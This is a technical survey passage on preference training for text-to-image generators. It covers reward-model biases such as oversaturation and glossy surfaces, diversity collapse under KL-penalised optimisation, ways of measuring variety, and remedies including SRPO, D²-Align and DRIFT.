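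For *Wan-Image* (2026), Alibaba's Wan Team trains its annotators in aesthetics and monitors the quality of their work, so their preferences reflect trained judgement more than the first impressions of Midjourney's volunteers do. The team sorts its data into domains and trains the generator in a sequence of stages it calls Cascade RL, which combines DPO, ReFL, a variant of GRPO and an in-house method that also follows the reward model's gradient. None of the prompts appear in the earlier supervised tuning, so the generator can't get a high reward by reproducing pictures it has memorised.

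The Wan Team found that a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs from the team's own annotations poorly predicted how well it would train a generator. The team built a separate benchmark from more varied sources and used it to choose the reward model's design. The RewardDance experiments supported this finding.

Cascade RL raised the "win score" by 15% to 50% over the supervised version, depending on the task. The report defines this score as

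win score = (wins + 0.5 × comparisons in which both images are good) / all comparisons

Suppose that in 100 comparisons, people prefer the supervised version in 30 and the new one in 45, rate both images good in 20, and rate both bad in 5. The scores are 40% and 55%, a gain of 15 percentage points, or 37.5% in relative terms. The report doesn't make clear which kind of gain it means or state how many people or prompts were behind the figures. The improvements also cover anatomy, lettering and realism, so even the largest gain doesn't measure taste alone.

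Prompt rewriting can also create a house style. When the Wan Team prepared examples for Wan-Image's prompt rewriter, it steered the rewritten prompts towards styles that the generator already handled well. A user who doesn't specify a style is then more likely to get one of those styles, regardless of what the annotators preferred.

### Judging a design

A poster for a bicycle shop's spring sale has to meet requirements that a picture of a bicycle does not. People must be able to read it. They should notice the sale first, then the date, then the address, an order designers call visual hierarchy. The green has to match the shop's own green. The layout also has to suit the place where the shop will use it, because one that is clear on a wall may be useless as a narrow banner on a phone.

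Someone choosing the more beautiful of two posters can miss all of this. White lettering on a yellow sky may look delicate and still be nearly invisible. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a widely used standard, measure contrast as

contrast = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

where L₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 to 1. White has a luminance of 1 and pure yellow about 0.93, so the contrast is only 1.07. Ordinary text needs at least 4.5. Black on the same yellow reaches about 19.6.

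A program can check a shop poster's contrast, the spelling of the address and whether the green is the exact shade required. These checks are good targets for reinforcement learning, as Flow-GRPO's large gain in text rendering suggests. Hierarchy and balance still need human judgment, but the judges have to know what the poster is for and have seen the shop's brand guide, or they can't tell, for example, that the green is wrong.

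Midjourney ran a one-day rating round on prompts for images containing text, hoping to tune version 8's typography. The instructions in *V8 Rating Party! (Round 2)* were still to pick the more beautiful image. That can help with garbled letters, which most people find ugly, but it gives raters no reason to reject an elegant poster with the wrong date.

The Qwen Team's own comparisons use criteria closer to a designer's. One task was to add a Chinese poem to a landscape. The team faulted two rival images because the characters were too small for the scene, and another because it included the poem twice. It praised its own model's image for its lettering size, traditional vertical layout and use of empty sky. The team chose the examples, so they are weak evidence of which model is best, but its criteria include placement and convention as well as correct characters.

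*Wan-Image* argues that professional work demands more than attractive pictures. Users can specify a palette by hex codes, the six-character codes that define exact screen colours, and set the proportion of each colour. They can also request transparent backgrounds and aspect ratios as narrow as 1:8. The prompt rewriter runs only for certain kinds of work, mostly posters, typography, diagrams and interfaces, where it plans the layout before the generator starts. For interactive editing and sets of related images, the team reports a pass rate of around 80% instead of a win score. A pass rate suits design better because an image can win a comparison and still be unusable.

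### Learning designers' preferences

Researchers were modelling design preferences well before text-to-image generators existed. In *Color Compatibility from Large Datasets* (2011), Peter O'Donovan, Aseem Agarwala and Aaron Hertzmann used online ratings of five-colour palettes to train a model that scores new palettes, and they also used it to suggest improvements to existing ones. A high score means that people tend to like the colours together, which is useful to a shop choosing its first palette but not to one that has already settled on its colours.

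In 2014 O'Donovan and colleagues applied a similar idea to typefaces. They asked people to compare fonts on qualities such as "dramatic" and "legible" and trained a model to estimate these qualities for other fonts. Designers could then search the same collection for a legible font for a road sign or a dramatic one for a horror poster. A single score for how much people like each font would not distinguish between the two.

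Professional designers also disagree about which design is better. Yi-Hao Peng, Jeffrey Bigham and Jason Wu collected about 12,000 comparisons of generated interface designs from 20 professional designers for *DesignPref* (2025). Agreement was only 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some designers may have imagined different users or purposes, so a fuller brief might have increased agreement. Still, the result is evidence against treating an expert panel as a source of one correct answer.

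There is little public evidence on whether commercial design tools learn from user feedback. In describing its Firefly generator, Adobe concentrates on where the training images came from, mainly licensed Adobe Stock pictures and public-domain work. Neither Adobe nor Canva appears to have published technical details of how users' ratings, edits or downloads train its generator. Edits could be more informative than votes, because a designer who keeps a layout but replaces every colour shows that the colours were the problem. They would also be hard to interpret without the designer's brief, since the original colours may have been attractive but wrong for the brand.

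## What preference training does to colour, light and finish

After training on people's choices, a generator may draw the same bicycle with stronger colours, brighter light and a smoother surface. The training has worked if people prefer the new pictures. If the changes raise the reward model's score but people would not consider them improvements, the generator is reward hacking.

### A test for reward hacking

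Researchers can test for reward hacking by giving the base model and the trained generator the same prompts and showing the pictures to people who don't know which model made which. If the reward has risen but people don't rate the trained generator's images higher, the extra reward came from hacking. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define hacking more strictly, requiring that people find the images worse.

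In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev with several methods, using HPSv2.1 as the reward each time. Ten trained annotators and three experts then rated images for 500 prompts, with five annotators on each prompt. The last three columns give the share of ratings in the top grade, "excellent".

| Training method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
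|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX.1-dev) | 0.289 | 22.67 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 22.93 | 8.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 23.03 | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 23.04 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% |

The first four methods raised the reward, but none raised the overall share of excellent ratings. DRaFT-LV's small drop could be due to chance, but ReFL's is harder to explain that way. SRPO, the team's own method, did not change the HPSv2.1 score but increased excellent ratings more than fivefold. The team used its own implementations of ReFL and DRaFT-LV, so the inventors of those methods might have got better results.

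PickScore was not used in the training, yet it rose for all five methods. A second reward model is therefore a poor substitute for human judges, probably because reward models trained on similar votes make similar mistakes. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, the images became oversaturated, yet PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor all rose slightly.

The test also needs a separate question for each quality, because a single question about which picture is better can hide a loss in one of them. In the human evaluation by Mao and colleagues, the generator they trained with their adversarial version of PickScore won 72.6% of comparisons with its base model on aesthetics, but they found that PickScore training still tended to reduce image quality.

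### How a small bias becomes a large shift

Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 to the score for each standard deviation of extra colour saturation, whether or not the colour suits the picture. This is hard to notice in an accuracy test because, when two equally good pictures differ by one standard deviation in saturation, the predicted chance that people choose the more saturated one rises only from 50% to 52.5%.

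Training on the same score has a much larger effect. If saturation follows a bell curve, the factor e^(reward/β) in the solution of the KL-penalised objective moves the whole curve by

shift = bias / β

standard deviations. With a bias of 0.1 and β of 0.05, the shift is 2, so the typical new picture is more saturated than about 98% of the old ones. Without a penalty, nothing in the objective stops the drift at all.

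The bias may start with real preferences. The blogger thesephist, in *epistemic calibration*, compares preference data to a wall of televisions in a shop, all set to their most vivid because untrained viewers pick the brightest picture. This is an analogy rather than an experiment, but it would explain much of the bias. If the brighter of two ordinary pictures usually wins, the reward model learns to score brighter pictures higher. At some point people would stop preferring the brighter picture, but the training pairs may contain few pictures bright enough to show where.

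Group-relative training can make this worse because its updates are inversely proportional to the spread of a group's scores, so small score differences can have a large effect. Wang and colleagues describe this as illusory advantage. If eight bicycle pictures are equally good and differ only in saturation, the whole update depends on saturation, however small the reward model's bias. In Wang and colleagues' runs, HPSv2 scores were closer together than those of another reward model, UnifiedReward, and training with HPSv2 failed sooner. Image quality collapsed at around step 160 while the score kept rising. This fits the explanation, although the two reward models also differ in other ways.

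ReFL and DRaFT can also change colour and texture most easily, because they train only on the late denoising steps. Shen, Li and colleagues blame this for much of these methods' reward hacking, but it can't be the main cause. Their own method, Direct-Align, also trains on early steps, yet it still received fewer excellent ratings than the base model when it used the ordinary reward.

### What each reward model pushes towards

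Several other teams have described what their generators drifted towards. Xue, Wu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX (*DanceGRPO*, 2025). Chen, Hu and colleagues also used FLUX (*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Hong, Kao and colleagues used Janus-Pro, which builds a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise (*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

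| Reward model | Reported tendency | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2, HPSv2.1 | Oversaturated colour | Wang and colleagues; Hong and colleagues |
| HPSv2 | Reddish tones | Shen, Li and colleagues |
| HPSv2.1 | "Oily", smooth or glossy surfaces | Xue and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
| PickScore | Purple images | Shen, Li and colleagues |
| PickScore | Oversaturated colour | Mao and colleagues |
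| ImageReward | Overexposed areas | Shen, Li and colleagues |
| UnifiedReward | Unnaturally dark images | Wang and colleagues |
| Grounding DINO (an object detector) | Simple scenes centred on the object | Hong and colleagues |

The evidence is strongest for HPSv2 and its update HPSv2.1, since teams using different generators and training methods report much the same look. Chen and colleagues found that training FLUX with Flow-GRPO raised its HPSv2.1 score from 0.310 to 0.367 but lowered its score on a separate aesthetic predictor from 6.42 to 5.89. In one of their examples, the prompt asked for minimalism and the image came out oily and over-rendered, but HPSv2.1 still scored it highly. Adding "realistic" to the prompt of a glossy image lowered its score, so the reward model does encode the difference between glossy and realistic, though it doesn't apply it when scoring against an ordinary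 prompt.

The scoring models also often fail to penalise distorted shapes. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, one sound and the other with a visible fault, such as a bent racket or a duplicated limb. HPS scored the sound image higher in 108 pairs, or 53%, which is close to chance. The aesthetic predictor did so in only 42%.

### One reward, two generators

A reward model's bias can help one generator and harm another. The best evidence comes from inpainting, where a generator fills in a masked part of an existing picture. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared nine reward models on two inpainting generators: BrushNet, a diffusion model whose pictures tend to be vibrant, and FLUX.1 Fill, a flow model whose pictures tend to be plain.

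For each prompt and masked picture, the generator produced 16 fillings. A reward model scored them, and the highest and lowest became the winner and loser in a pair for DPO training. Everything else stayed the same from one reward model to the next. As a control, the team also trained on pairs chosen at random. GPT-4 then scored the results for aesthetics, structure and fit to the prompt. These are its scores on two benchmarks, BrushBench and EditBench:

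| Training pairs chosen by | BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 79.4 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
| Chance | 79.2 | 56.8 | 83.5 | 66.9 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 57.7 | 84.7 | 68.2 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 59.6 | 84.2 | 67.1 |
| All nine combined | 82.2 | 59.0 | 84.6 | 67.5 |

Training on random pairs changed almost nothing, so the gains came from the reward models' choices and not from DPO training itself. In the sample images, HPSv2 pushed towards bright light, intricate detail and vivid colour, while PickScore pushed towards dim light, simple composition and muted colour. HPSv2 made BrushNet's already vibrant images garish but improved FLUX.1 Fill's plainer ones, which may explain why PickScore suited BrushNet and HPSv2 suited FLUX.1 Fill.

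Training on more HPSv2 data kept raising the scores from four reward models, but GPT-4's scores fell in the later stages. The combined reward, which averages the nine models' rankings, held up better. Compared with the nine single rewards, it came first in none of the table's four columns but second in three. That makes it a sensible choice for a developer who doesn't know a generator's existing biases.

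The descriptions of colour and light are based on looking at example images, not on measurements. GPT-4 was used in place of human judges to compare the reward models. Thirty volunteers compared the finished models with rivals, and they preferred the version of FLUX.1 Fill trained on the combined reward to PowerPaint, another inpainting model, by 47% to 18%, with the rest ties. But they weren't asked to choose between the HPSv2 and PickScore versions.

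The muted look attributed to PickScore here also conflicts with the oversaturation that Mao and colleagues report. Inpainting may limit the drift towards saturated colour, because the new part has to match the picture around it, and DPO on a fixed set of pairs may change the model less than reinforcement learning does. Measuring average saturation before and after training would be an easy way to check.

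### Remedies that combine or compare

Adding a second reward helps only partly. When Xue and colleagues trained FLUX on HPSv2.1 alone, its GenEval score fell from 0.659 to 0.561. Adding CLIP to the reward raised the score to 0.687 and made the pictures look less oily. But in tests by Chen and colleagues, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO both still scored about 0.4 below the base model on the aesthetic predictor after CLIP was added. Wang and colleagues found that the same combination reduced oversaturation without removing it, and Hong and colleagues still saw saturated images after adding an object detector to HPS.

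A plausible reason, given by Shen, Li and colleagues, is that CLIP tends towards underexposed images and HPSv2.1 towards oversaturated ones, so adding the two scores trades one bias against the other without removing either. The result also depends on the weight given to each score.

Pairwise rewards improve an image's look more than its match to the prompt. Wang and colleagues ran a control that kept UnifiedReward's scores but turned them into win rates by comparing images within each group. This change alone greatly reduced the drift towards dark images, but it raised the score for following prompts by less than a point. The full method, with its reasoning judge, raised that score by almost six points, so most of the gain came from the better judge.

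Their explanation is that win rates spread the group's rewards more widely. That can't be quite right, because the method rescales win rates the same way it rescales scores. A more likely reason is that rankings limit outliers. In a group of eight, one image with an extremely high score can get an advantage of up to 2.65, while the winner of a consistent ranking gets only 1.53.

Computing the rewards for one training step took 7 seconds instead of 3, and randomly reversing 10% of the comparisons lowered the prompt score by only 1.5 points.

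### Remedies that hold the generator back

Early stopping works if someone knows when to stop. Ba and colleagues trained a generator on CLIP alone and tracked other scorers as they went:

| Training step | CLIP | HPS |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | −0.08% |
| 300 | +6.56% | −2.58% |
| 400 | +7.27% | −2.78% |

Stopping at step 200 would have kept nearly half of the CLIP gain with almost no drop in HPS. But the developer can't find that stopping point from the CLIP curve alone, and needs people or another scorer to identify it. Ba and colleagues use GPT-4o to look for early signs of collapse. When it finds them, the program drops the reward model responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint.

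They also set a target for each prompt, taken from the best combinations of scores the generator has already reached on that prompt, instead of always training it to score higher. The highest score a good image would deserve may be lower for a plain grey wall than for a sunset, and beyond that point the generator can gain only by exploiting errors in the scoring. Their full method won nearly 80% of human comparisons.

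A KL penalty limits the size of the drift but not its direction. In the saturation example, doubling β halves the shift in saturation, but it also halves any real improvement that the reward model recognises. This may be why Mao and colleagues gained so little from the penalty. Xue and colleagues dropped it because it made little difference.

Slower training has the same drawback. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) reports that ordinary Diffusion-DPO made FLUX.1-dev collapse, and that cutting the learning rate to a hundredth prevented the collapse but left the generator almost unchanged. *AR-GRPO* (2025) rounds CLIP and HPSv2 scores to three levels, so tiny gains within a level don't raise the rounded score. It also keeps the unrounded scores in the reward, so training still partly rewards those gains.

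### Remedies that correct the reward

SRPO, the method that did so well with human raters, scores each picture twice. It pairs the prompt once with a wanted quality, such as realism, and once with an unwanted one, such as a computer-rendered look. The reward is the difference:

reward = image vector · (text vector with wanted words − text vector with unwanted words)

If a reddish tint raises both scores equally, subtracting one from the other cancels its effect. Adding this subtraction to Direct-Align, with the training method otherwise unchanged, raised the share of excellent ratings from 3.9% to 29.4%. This is good evidence that correcting the reward matters more than which denoising steps are trained. Someone still has to choose the words that set the style.

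Mao and colleagues use an adversarial reward that is corrected during training. When the generator's pictures get a higher average PickScore than the reference pictures, the program treats this as a sign of hacking and retrains PickScore so that it scores the references higher again. Each new exploit therefore stops increasing the reward once the reward model has learned to detect it.

The references determine which look the training favours. In the main experiments they came from Qwen-Image, so the generator moved towards that model's look rather than towards photographs. With anime or science-fiction references, the generator took on those styles. Two hundred references worked about as well as a thousand, so a developer who wanted natural light and skin could plausibly collect enough real photographs.

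Hong and colleagues added a reward for images without visible faults, using about 200 labelled examples. Together with HPS, this reward raised Janus-Pro's realism score on the WISE benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58, but the model's aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. The Arena study's detectors for garbled text and lost style are narrower versions of the same idea.

### Where the "AI look" comes from

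*the rise of opinionated models* (2025) describes the look as shiny and bright, with waxy skin and too much background blur, and finds it in images from Midjourney, Google and OpenAI. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), 19 models tried to spot generated portraits and explained their answers. Excessive smoothness came up in 49% of the explanations and skin texture in 45%, though these explanations may not reflect what the answers depended on.

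Preference training can produce parts of this look. Wang and colleagues compared versions of FLUX.1-dev that differed only in their preference training, using the same prompts, starting noise and guidance setting. Training with HPSv2 made the images too saturated, and training with UnifiedReward made them too dark. Guidance and the original training data can't explain this difference, because both were the same.

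But much of the look was there before these experiments began. Raters judged the unmodified FLUX.1-dev excellent for realism only 8.2% of the time. Its maker, Black Forest Labs, had distilled it to imitate the guided output of a stronger model. Ho and Salimans found that strong guidance saturates colours, so some of that saturation may now be in the weights. Filtering the training pictures with an aesthetic predictor could also have contributed, as could any preference tuning by Black Forest Labs. FLUX.1-dev is therefore a baseline for later training, but it can't be treated as a generator untouched by human taste.

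A lack of realistic training pictures is a less convincing explanation. SRPO raised the share of excellent ratings for realism to 38.9% after ten minutes of training on 32 GPUs. That is too little training to teach a generator photography, so FLUX.1-dev must already have been able to make more natural pictures but seldom did. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025) summarises the work of Krea, which built a version of FLUX to avoid the look, and similarly argues that the later stages of training largely determine how good the images seem. Those stages include tuning on hand-picked images as well as preference training.

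Preference rewards can also improve colour and light. *Ar2Can* (2025), a system for drawing several recognisable people in one picture, uses HPSv3 alongside rewards for identity and other requirements. Without HPSv3, its images had flat lighting, unnatural colours and poor balance. Ma, Shui and colleagues trained HPSv3 partly on real photographs, which may help. The other rewards also left less room to exploit HPSv3.

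To separate the effects of aesthetic filtering, distillation and preference training, a developer would need copies of one generator saved before and after each stage. The developer would then run every copy on the same prompts at several guidance strengths, have people rate the images, and use a program to measure saturation and fine texture. Experiments that start from FLUX.1-dev can isolate only the effect of the training they add.

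## What preference training does to variety

When people compare one picture from each of two image generators, they can notice that a bicycle looks too glossy, but not that its generator draws nearly the same bicycle every time. A generator can therefore keep winning comparisons while losing most of its variety. Researchers call a sharp loss of this kind diversity collapse.

### Four kinds of variety

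If one person types "a bicycle" twenty times, the pictures may differ in season, camera angle and medium. This variety within a prompt comes from the starting noise. Variety across prompts is how much the pictures differ from one request to another. A generator has lost some of it if its bicycles and cathedrals all stand in the same golden evening light. Range on request is the ability to draw a woodcut, a photograph or a Cubist painting when a user asks for one. Variety across users is how much the pictures differ across everything that many people make with the same tool, each using their own prompts.

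A generator can lose one kind of variety and keep another. One that always draws the same bicycle for "a bicycle" but draws a good woodcut when asked has no variety within a prompt and an excellent range on request. Qwen-Image, the 2025 predecessor of Qwen-Image-2.0, tends toward this pattern. In *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had eight released generators make 100 pictures for each of 85 prompts. Qwen-Image's pictures varied least within a prompt but had the highest CLIP score, which measures fit to the prompt. A generator can also do the opposite, picking its lighting at random and ignoring what the user asked for.

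### How researchers measure variety

Most studies measure variety as the average distance between every pair of pictures in a set. Two of the distances used are LPIPS and DreamSim. LPIPS compares a vision network's internal responses to the two pictures at several depths, so it picks up texture, colour and the position of objects. DreamSim was trained on people's judgments of which of two generated pictures looks more like a third, and it responds more to subject, pose and layout.

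The choice of which pictures to compare matters as much as the choice of distance measure. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) report two LPIPS averages in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, one over all pairs of pictures and one over pairs from the same prompt. They trained on 40 animal prompts, so most pairs in the overall average show two different animals. A generator that always produced the same picture for each animal could still score fairly well on that average.

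An average distance can also hide clusters. Suppose ten pictures form two groups of five, identical within each group and completely different between groups. The average distance is 25/45, or 0.56. Ten pictures that all differ from one another by 0.56 have the same average, although a user would see far more variety in them. The Vendi score separates the two cases:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

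The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities, divided by the number of pictures. Ten identical pictures score 1 and ten completely different ones score 10, so the score is roughly the number of different pictures in the set. The two groups of five score 2, and the evenly spread set scores 6.

The Vendi score depends heavily on the network used to measure similarity. For 100 pictures from FLUX.1-dev, Tan and colleagues got 5.14 with DINO features, 2.61 with CLIP and 1.15 with PickScore. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same features and the same kind of picture set.

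Chen and colleagues built a benchmark, DivGenBench, mainly to test range on request. It has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four qualities:

- Identity. The prompts describe portraits of people who differ in age, ethnicity, gender and features such as arched eyebrows. A face-recognition network turns each face into 512 numbers, and the score is the average cosine similarity between faces. Lower is more varied.
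- Style. The prompts name 27 historical art styles. For each picture, a program finds the closest painting in a large collection from WikiArt, then counts how many different paintings it has found. From this it estimates what share of the collection an unlimited supply of such pictures would reach, and divides by the same estimate for real paintings.
- Layout. For several pictures from one prompt, such as three boats on a white background, an object detector draws boxes around the objects. The score is 1 minus the average overlap between matched boxes.
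- Tone. The score adds up the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across the pictures.

The layout score measures variety within a prompt, although Chen and colleagues present the whole benchmark as a test of following varied instructions. None of the four formulas measures whether a picture matches its prompt. A generator that drew neon colours when asked for muted ones, and muted colours when asked for neon, would still get the maximum score for tone.

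### Why a perfect reward still narrows the output

Suppose the base model answers "a bicycle" with a photograph 50% of the time, a watercolour 30% of the time and a woodcut 20% of the time, and that these have rewards of 1, 2 and 3. Write qᵢ for the base share of each medium, pᵢ for its share after training and rᵢ for its reward. The KL-penalised objective is

J = Σ pᵢrᵢ − β Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Since rᵢ equals β ln e^(rᵢ/β), the two sums combine into one:

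J = β Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢe^(rᵢ/β) / pᵢ)

Now let Z be the sum of all the qᵢe^(rᵢ/β), and define p\*ᵢ = qᵢe^(rᵢ/β) / Z, which makes the shares add up to 1. The objective becomes

J = β ln Z − β KL(p ‖ p\*)

Training can't change Z, because Z depends only on the base model, the rewards and β. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when p equals p\*. The best possible generator is therefore p\*, which is the base probability multiplied by e^(reward/β) and then rescaled.

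| | Photograph | Watercolour | Woodcut | Effective number of media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.8 |
| β = 2 | 33% | 32% | 35% | 3.0 |
| β = 1 | 18% | 29% | 53% | 2.7 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.1% | 2.7% | 97% | 1.1 |

The last column gives the Vendi score, assuming that pictures in the same medium are identical and pictures in different media have nothing in common. Mild training makes the output slightly more varied here, because a medium that the base model seldom used becomes more common. At β = 1, woodcuts replace photographs as the most common medium, and total variety hardly changes. Variety collapses when β is small compared with the gaps between rewards. A reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds between two media by 2.7 when β is 1, and by 55 when β is 0.25.

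The photographs would disappear even if the numbers 1, 2 and 3 were exactly how much people like each medium on average. The objective measures only the quality of each picture, not the variety among them, so more accurate preference data can't prevent the loss.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, likewise treat the collapse as the result of optimising this objective correctly. They add that probability can concentrate on some answers even when several have equal rewards. In the bicycle example, equal rewards would leave the shares at 50, 30 and 20%, and a medium that the base model uses once in a thousand pictures would stay that rare even if its pictures were just as good. Their remedy rescales the rewards so that the best possible generator gives substantial probability to every kind of high-reward answer. They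 report that it worked for language models and for models that design molecules, but how well it would work for pictures remains open.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and correctly concludes that the generator can't collapse completely, because every option the base model can produce keeps some probability. But that probability can be too small to help a user. At β = 0.25, someone who generated 100 images of bicycles would have about an 8% chance of seeing even one photograph.

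*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to the average-reward term. A KL penalty only counteracts that term, so developers have to tune it carefully. The paper's alternative divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome, which makes the final shares proportional to the rewards (17, 33 and 50% in the example). This would suit rewards with a meaningful zero, which scores learned from comparisons lack. Adding 5 to all three scores, which should make no difference, would change the shares to 29, 33 and 38%.

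### Why the usual safeguards are weak

Training can produce a narrower range of images than the formula predicts. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that the penalty is computed from pictures the current generator makes. Once photographs stop appearing in the training batches, no gradient brings them back.

Tan and colleagues measured the effect of the KL penalty when training FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO on PickScore. Without the penalty, the model's Vendi score, computed from DINO features, fell from 5.14 to 2.82, while its PickScore rose from 0.226 to 0.243. With the penalty, the Vendi score was 3.64 and the PickScore 0.233. The penalty therefore preserved about a third of the variety that was otherwise lost, but gave up more than half of the gain in reward. These proportions would change with the penalty's weight, β.

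Language-model developers often add an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for keeping its next choice uncertain. Tan and colleagues show why this fails in flow models. The sampler adds noise of a fixed size at each step, so the step's entropy is the same before and after training. Training changes where the steps lead, so twenty runs can each receive as much random noise as before and still produce the same bicycle. When Tan and colleagues added the standard bonus, the Vendi score was 2.74, slightly lower than without it.

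### Preference Mode Collapse

Chen and colleagues use the name Preference Mode Collapse for reward hacking in which a generator produces only a few looks that the reward model scores highly. They trained FLUX.1-dev with four methods, including their own, D²-Align. They used each method once with HPSv2.1 alone as the reward and once with HPSv2.1 combined with CLIP, then tested every version on DivGenBench.

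| Training | Face similarity (lower is more varied) | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX.1-dev) | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO, HPSv2.1 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPSv2.1 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO, HPSv2.1 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align, HPSv2.1 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| DanceGRPO, with CLIP | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
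| Flow-GRPO, with CLIP | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| SRPO, with CLIP | 0.306 | 0.198 | 0.559 | 0.402 |
| D²-Align, with CLIP | 0.237 | 0.247 | 0.631 | 0.418 |

Training with Flow-GRPO on HPSv2.1 removed three quarters of the base model's style coverage and more than half of its tonal range. In the sample pictures, the two GRPO methods produced nearly the same face for prompts that described different people, and the images lacked low-key lighting or black and white even when the prompts requested them.

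Preference training can reduce one kind of variety while increasing another. DanceGRPO with CLIP produced slightly more varied faces than the base model, but its style coverage fell by 40%. SRPO on HPSv2.1 increased variety in style but reduced it in tone. Reporting only one of these scores could therefore make the same generator appear more varied or less varied, depending on which score was chosen.

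D²-Align changes the reward before it trains the generator. HPSv2.1, like CLIP, compares a picture's vector with the prompt's. In the first stage, the generator stays frozen and the program learns a correction vector b over 3,000 steps, choosing it so that the generator's existing pictures score as high as possible. Apart from a rescaling step, the corrected score compares the picture with

prompt vector + 2b

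at the recommended setting. In the second stage, the program trains the generator on the corrected score for 20 steps.

Chen and colleagues say b removes the reward model's bias, and it worked better than adding hand-picked words such as "realistic". Because D²-Align fits b to pictures from the base model, the corrected score is probably also higher for pictures like the ones that model already makes. The method may therefore work partly as a milder KL penalty that acts on the reward.

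The comparison is also unequal because D²-Align pushed the score less far. The two GRPO methods trained for 300 steps and raised HPSv2.1 above 0.36, while D²-Align reached 0.343. Step counts alone are not very informative, since the methods take very different kinds of step. An earlier checkpoint of Flow-GRPO would presumably have kept more variety too.

Human votes strengthen the case for D²-Align. Twenty evaluators compared images that the base model, DanceGRPO, Flow-GRPO, SRPO and D²-Align generated from 100 prompts. They didn't know which model had made each image, and they picked D²-Align's as the best overall 48.2% of the time. If the models were equally good, each would have been picked about 20% of the time. D²-Align's share for colour alone was 29.0%, so detail and fit to the prompt contributed more to the result.

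In a second study with 80 sets of pictures, 20 evaluators chose the model that best showed the requested variety. D²-Align won 37.3% of the votes on style, against 18.2% for the base model and 8.6% for Flow-GRPO. On tone, the shares were 33.7%, 26.7% and 7.7%. The evaluators could see what each prompt had asked for, which the benchmark's formulas don't take into account. For the versions tested, D²-Align kept its variety with no loss in human preference.

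### Rewarding pictures for being different

Another approach rewards the generator directly for variety. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* introduces DRIFT, which adds a bonus for how much a picture differs from the others in its group, as measured by DreamSim. The bonus has an upper limit because a broken picture can also differ from all the others. DRIFT also adds random noise to the prompt's vectors during training. It generates twice as many pictures as it needs and keeps a group with similar scores, which leaves out extreme scores that would cause large updates.

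Liu, Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on PickScore, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Recall here is the share of the base model's range that the trained generator still covers.

| Training | Reward | DreamSim distance | Vendi score | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 | 0.748 | 79.0 | 1.00 |
| GRPO | 0.593 | 0.380 | 36.9 | 0.20 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.550 | 0.415 | 43.7 | 0.29 |
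| DRIFT | 0.919 | 0.570 | 44.9 | 0.30 |

DRIFT got a much higher reward than ordinary GRPO and kept more variety by every measure. But even DRIFT lost 70% of the base model's range. Its largest advantage over GRPO with a KL penalty is in DreamSim distance, the measure it trained on. The two methods are nearly equal on the Vendi score and recall. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, recall fell to 0.17 under DRIFT and 0.07 under GRPO.

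Liu, Li and colleagues offer a proof that the bonus leaves the best possible generator unchanged. But by their formula, the total bonus over a denoising run equals a constant times the finished picture's difference from its group. Such a bonus must change which pictures get the highest reward, which is presumably why it helps.

Tan and colleagues reward a related quantity they call perceptual entropy, which is large when the random noise in a denoising step changes something that a vision network can detect. One version, Perc-VC, used PickScore's own image encoder as that network. It brought the Vendi score of FLUX.1-dev to 5.44 with DINO features, slightly above the base model, at a PickScore of 0.240. With CLIP features, the Vendi score rose from the base model's 2.61 to 7.33. A version that used DINO as the network scored 6.88 with DINO features and 3.94 with CLIP features. PickScore is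 a retrained CLIP, so each version gained most in the kind of features it trained on. A generator can apparently hack a variety score much as it hacks a preference score, so researchers need to test variety with a network that played no part in the training.

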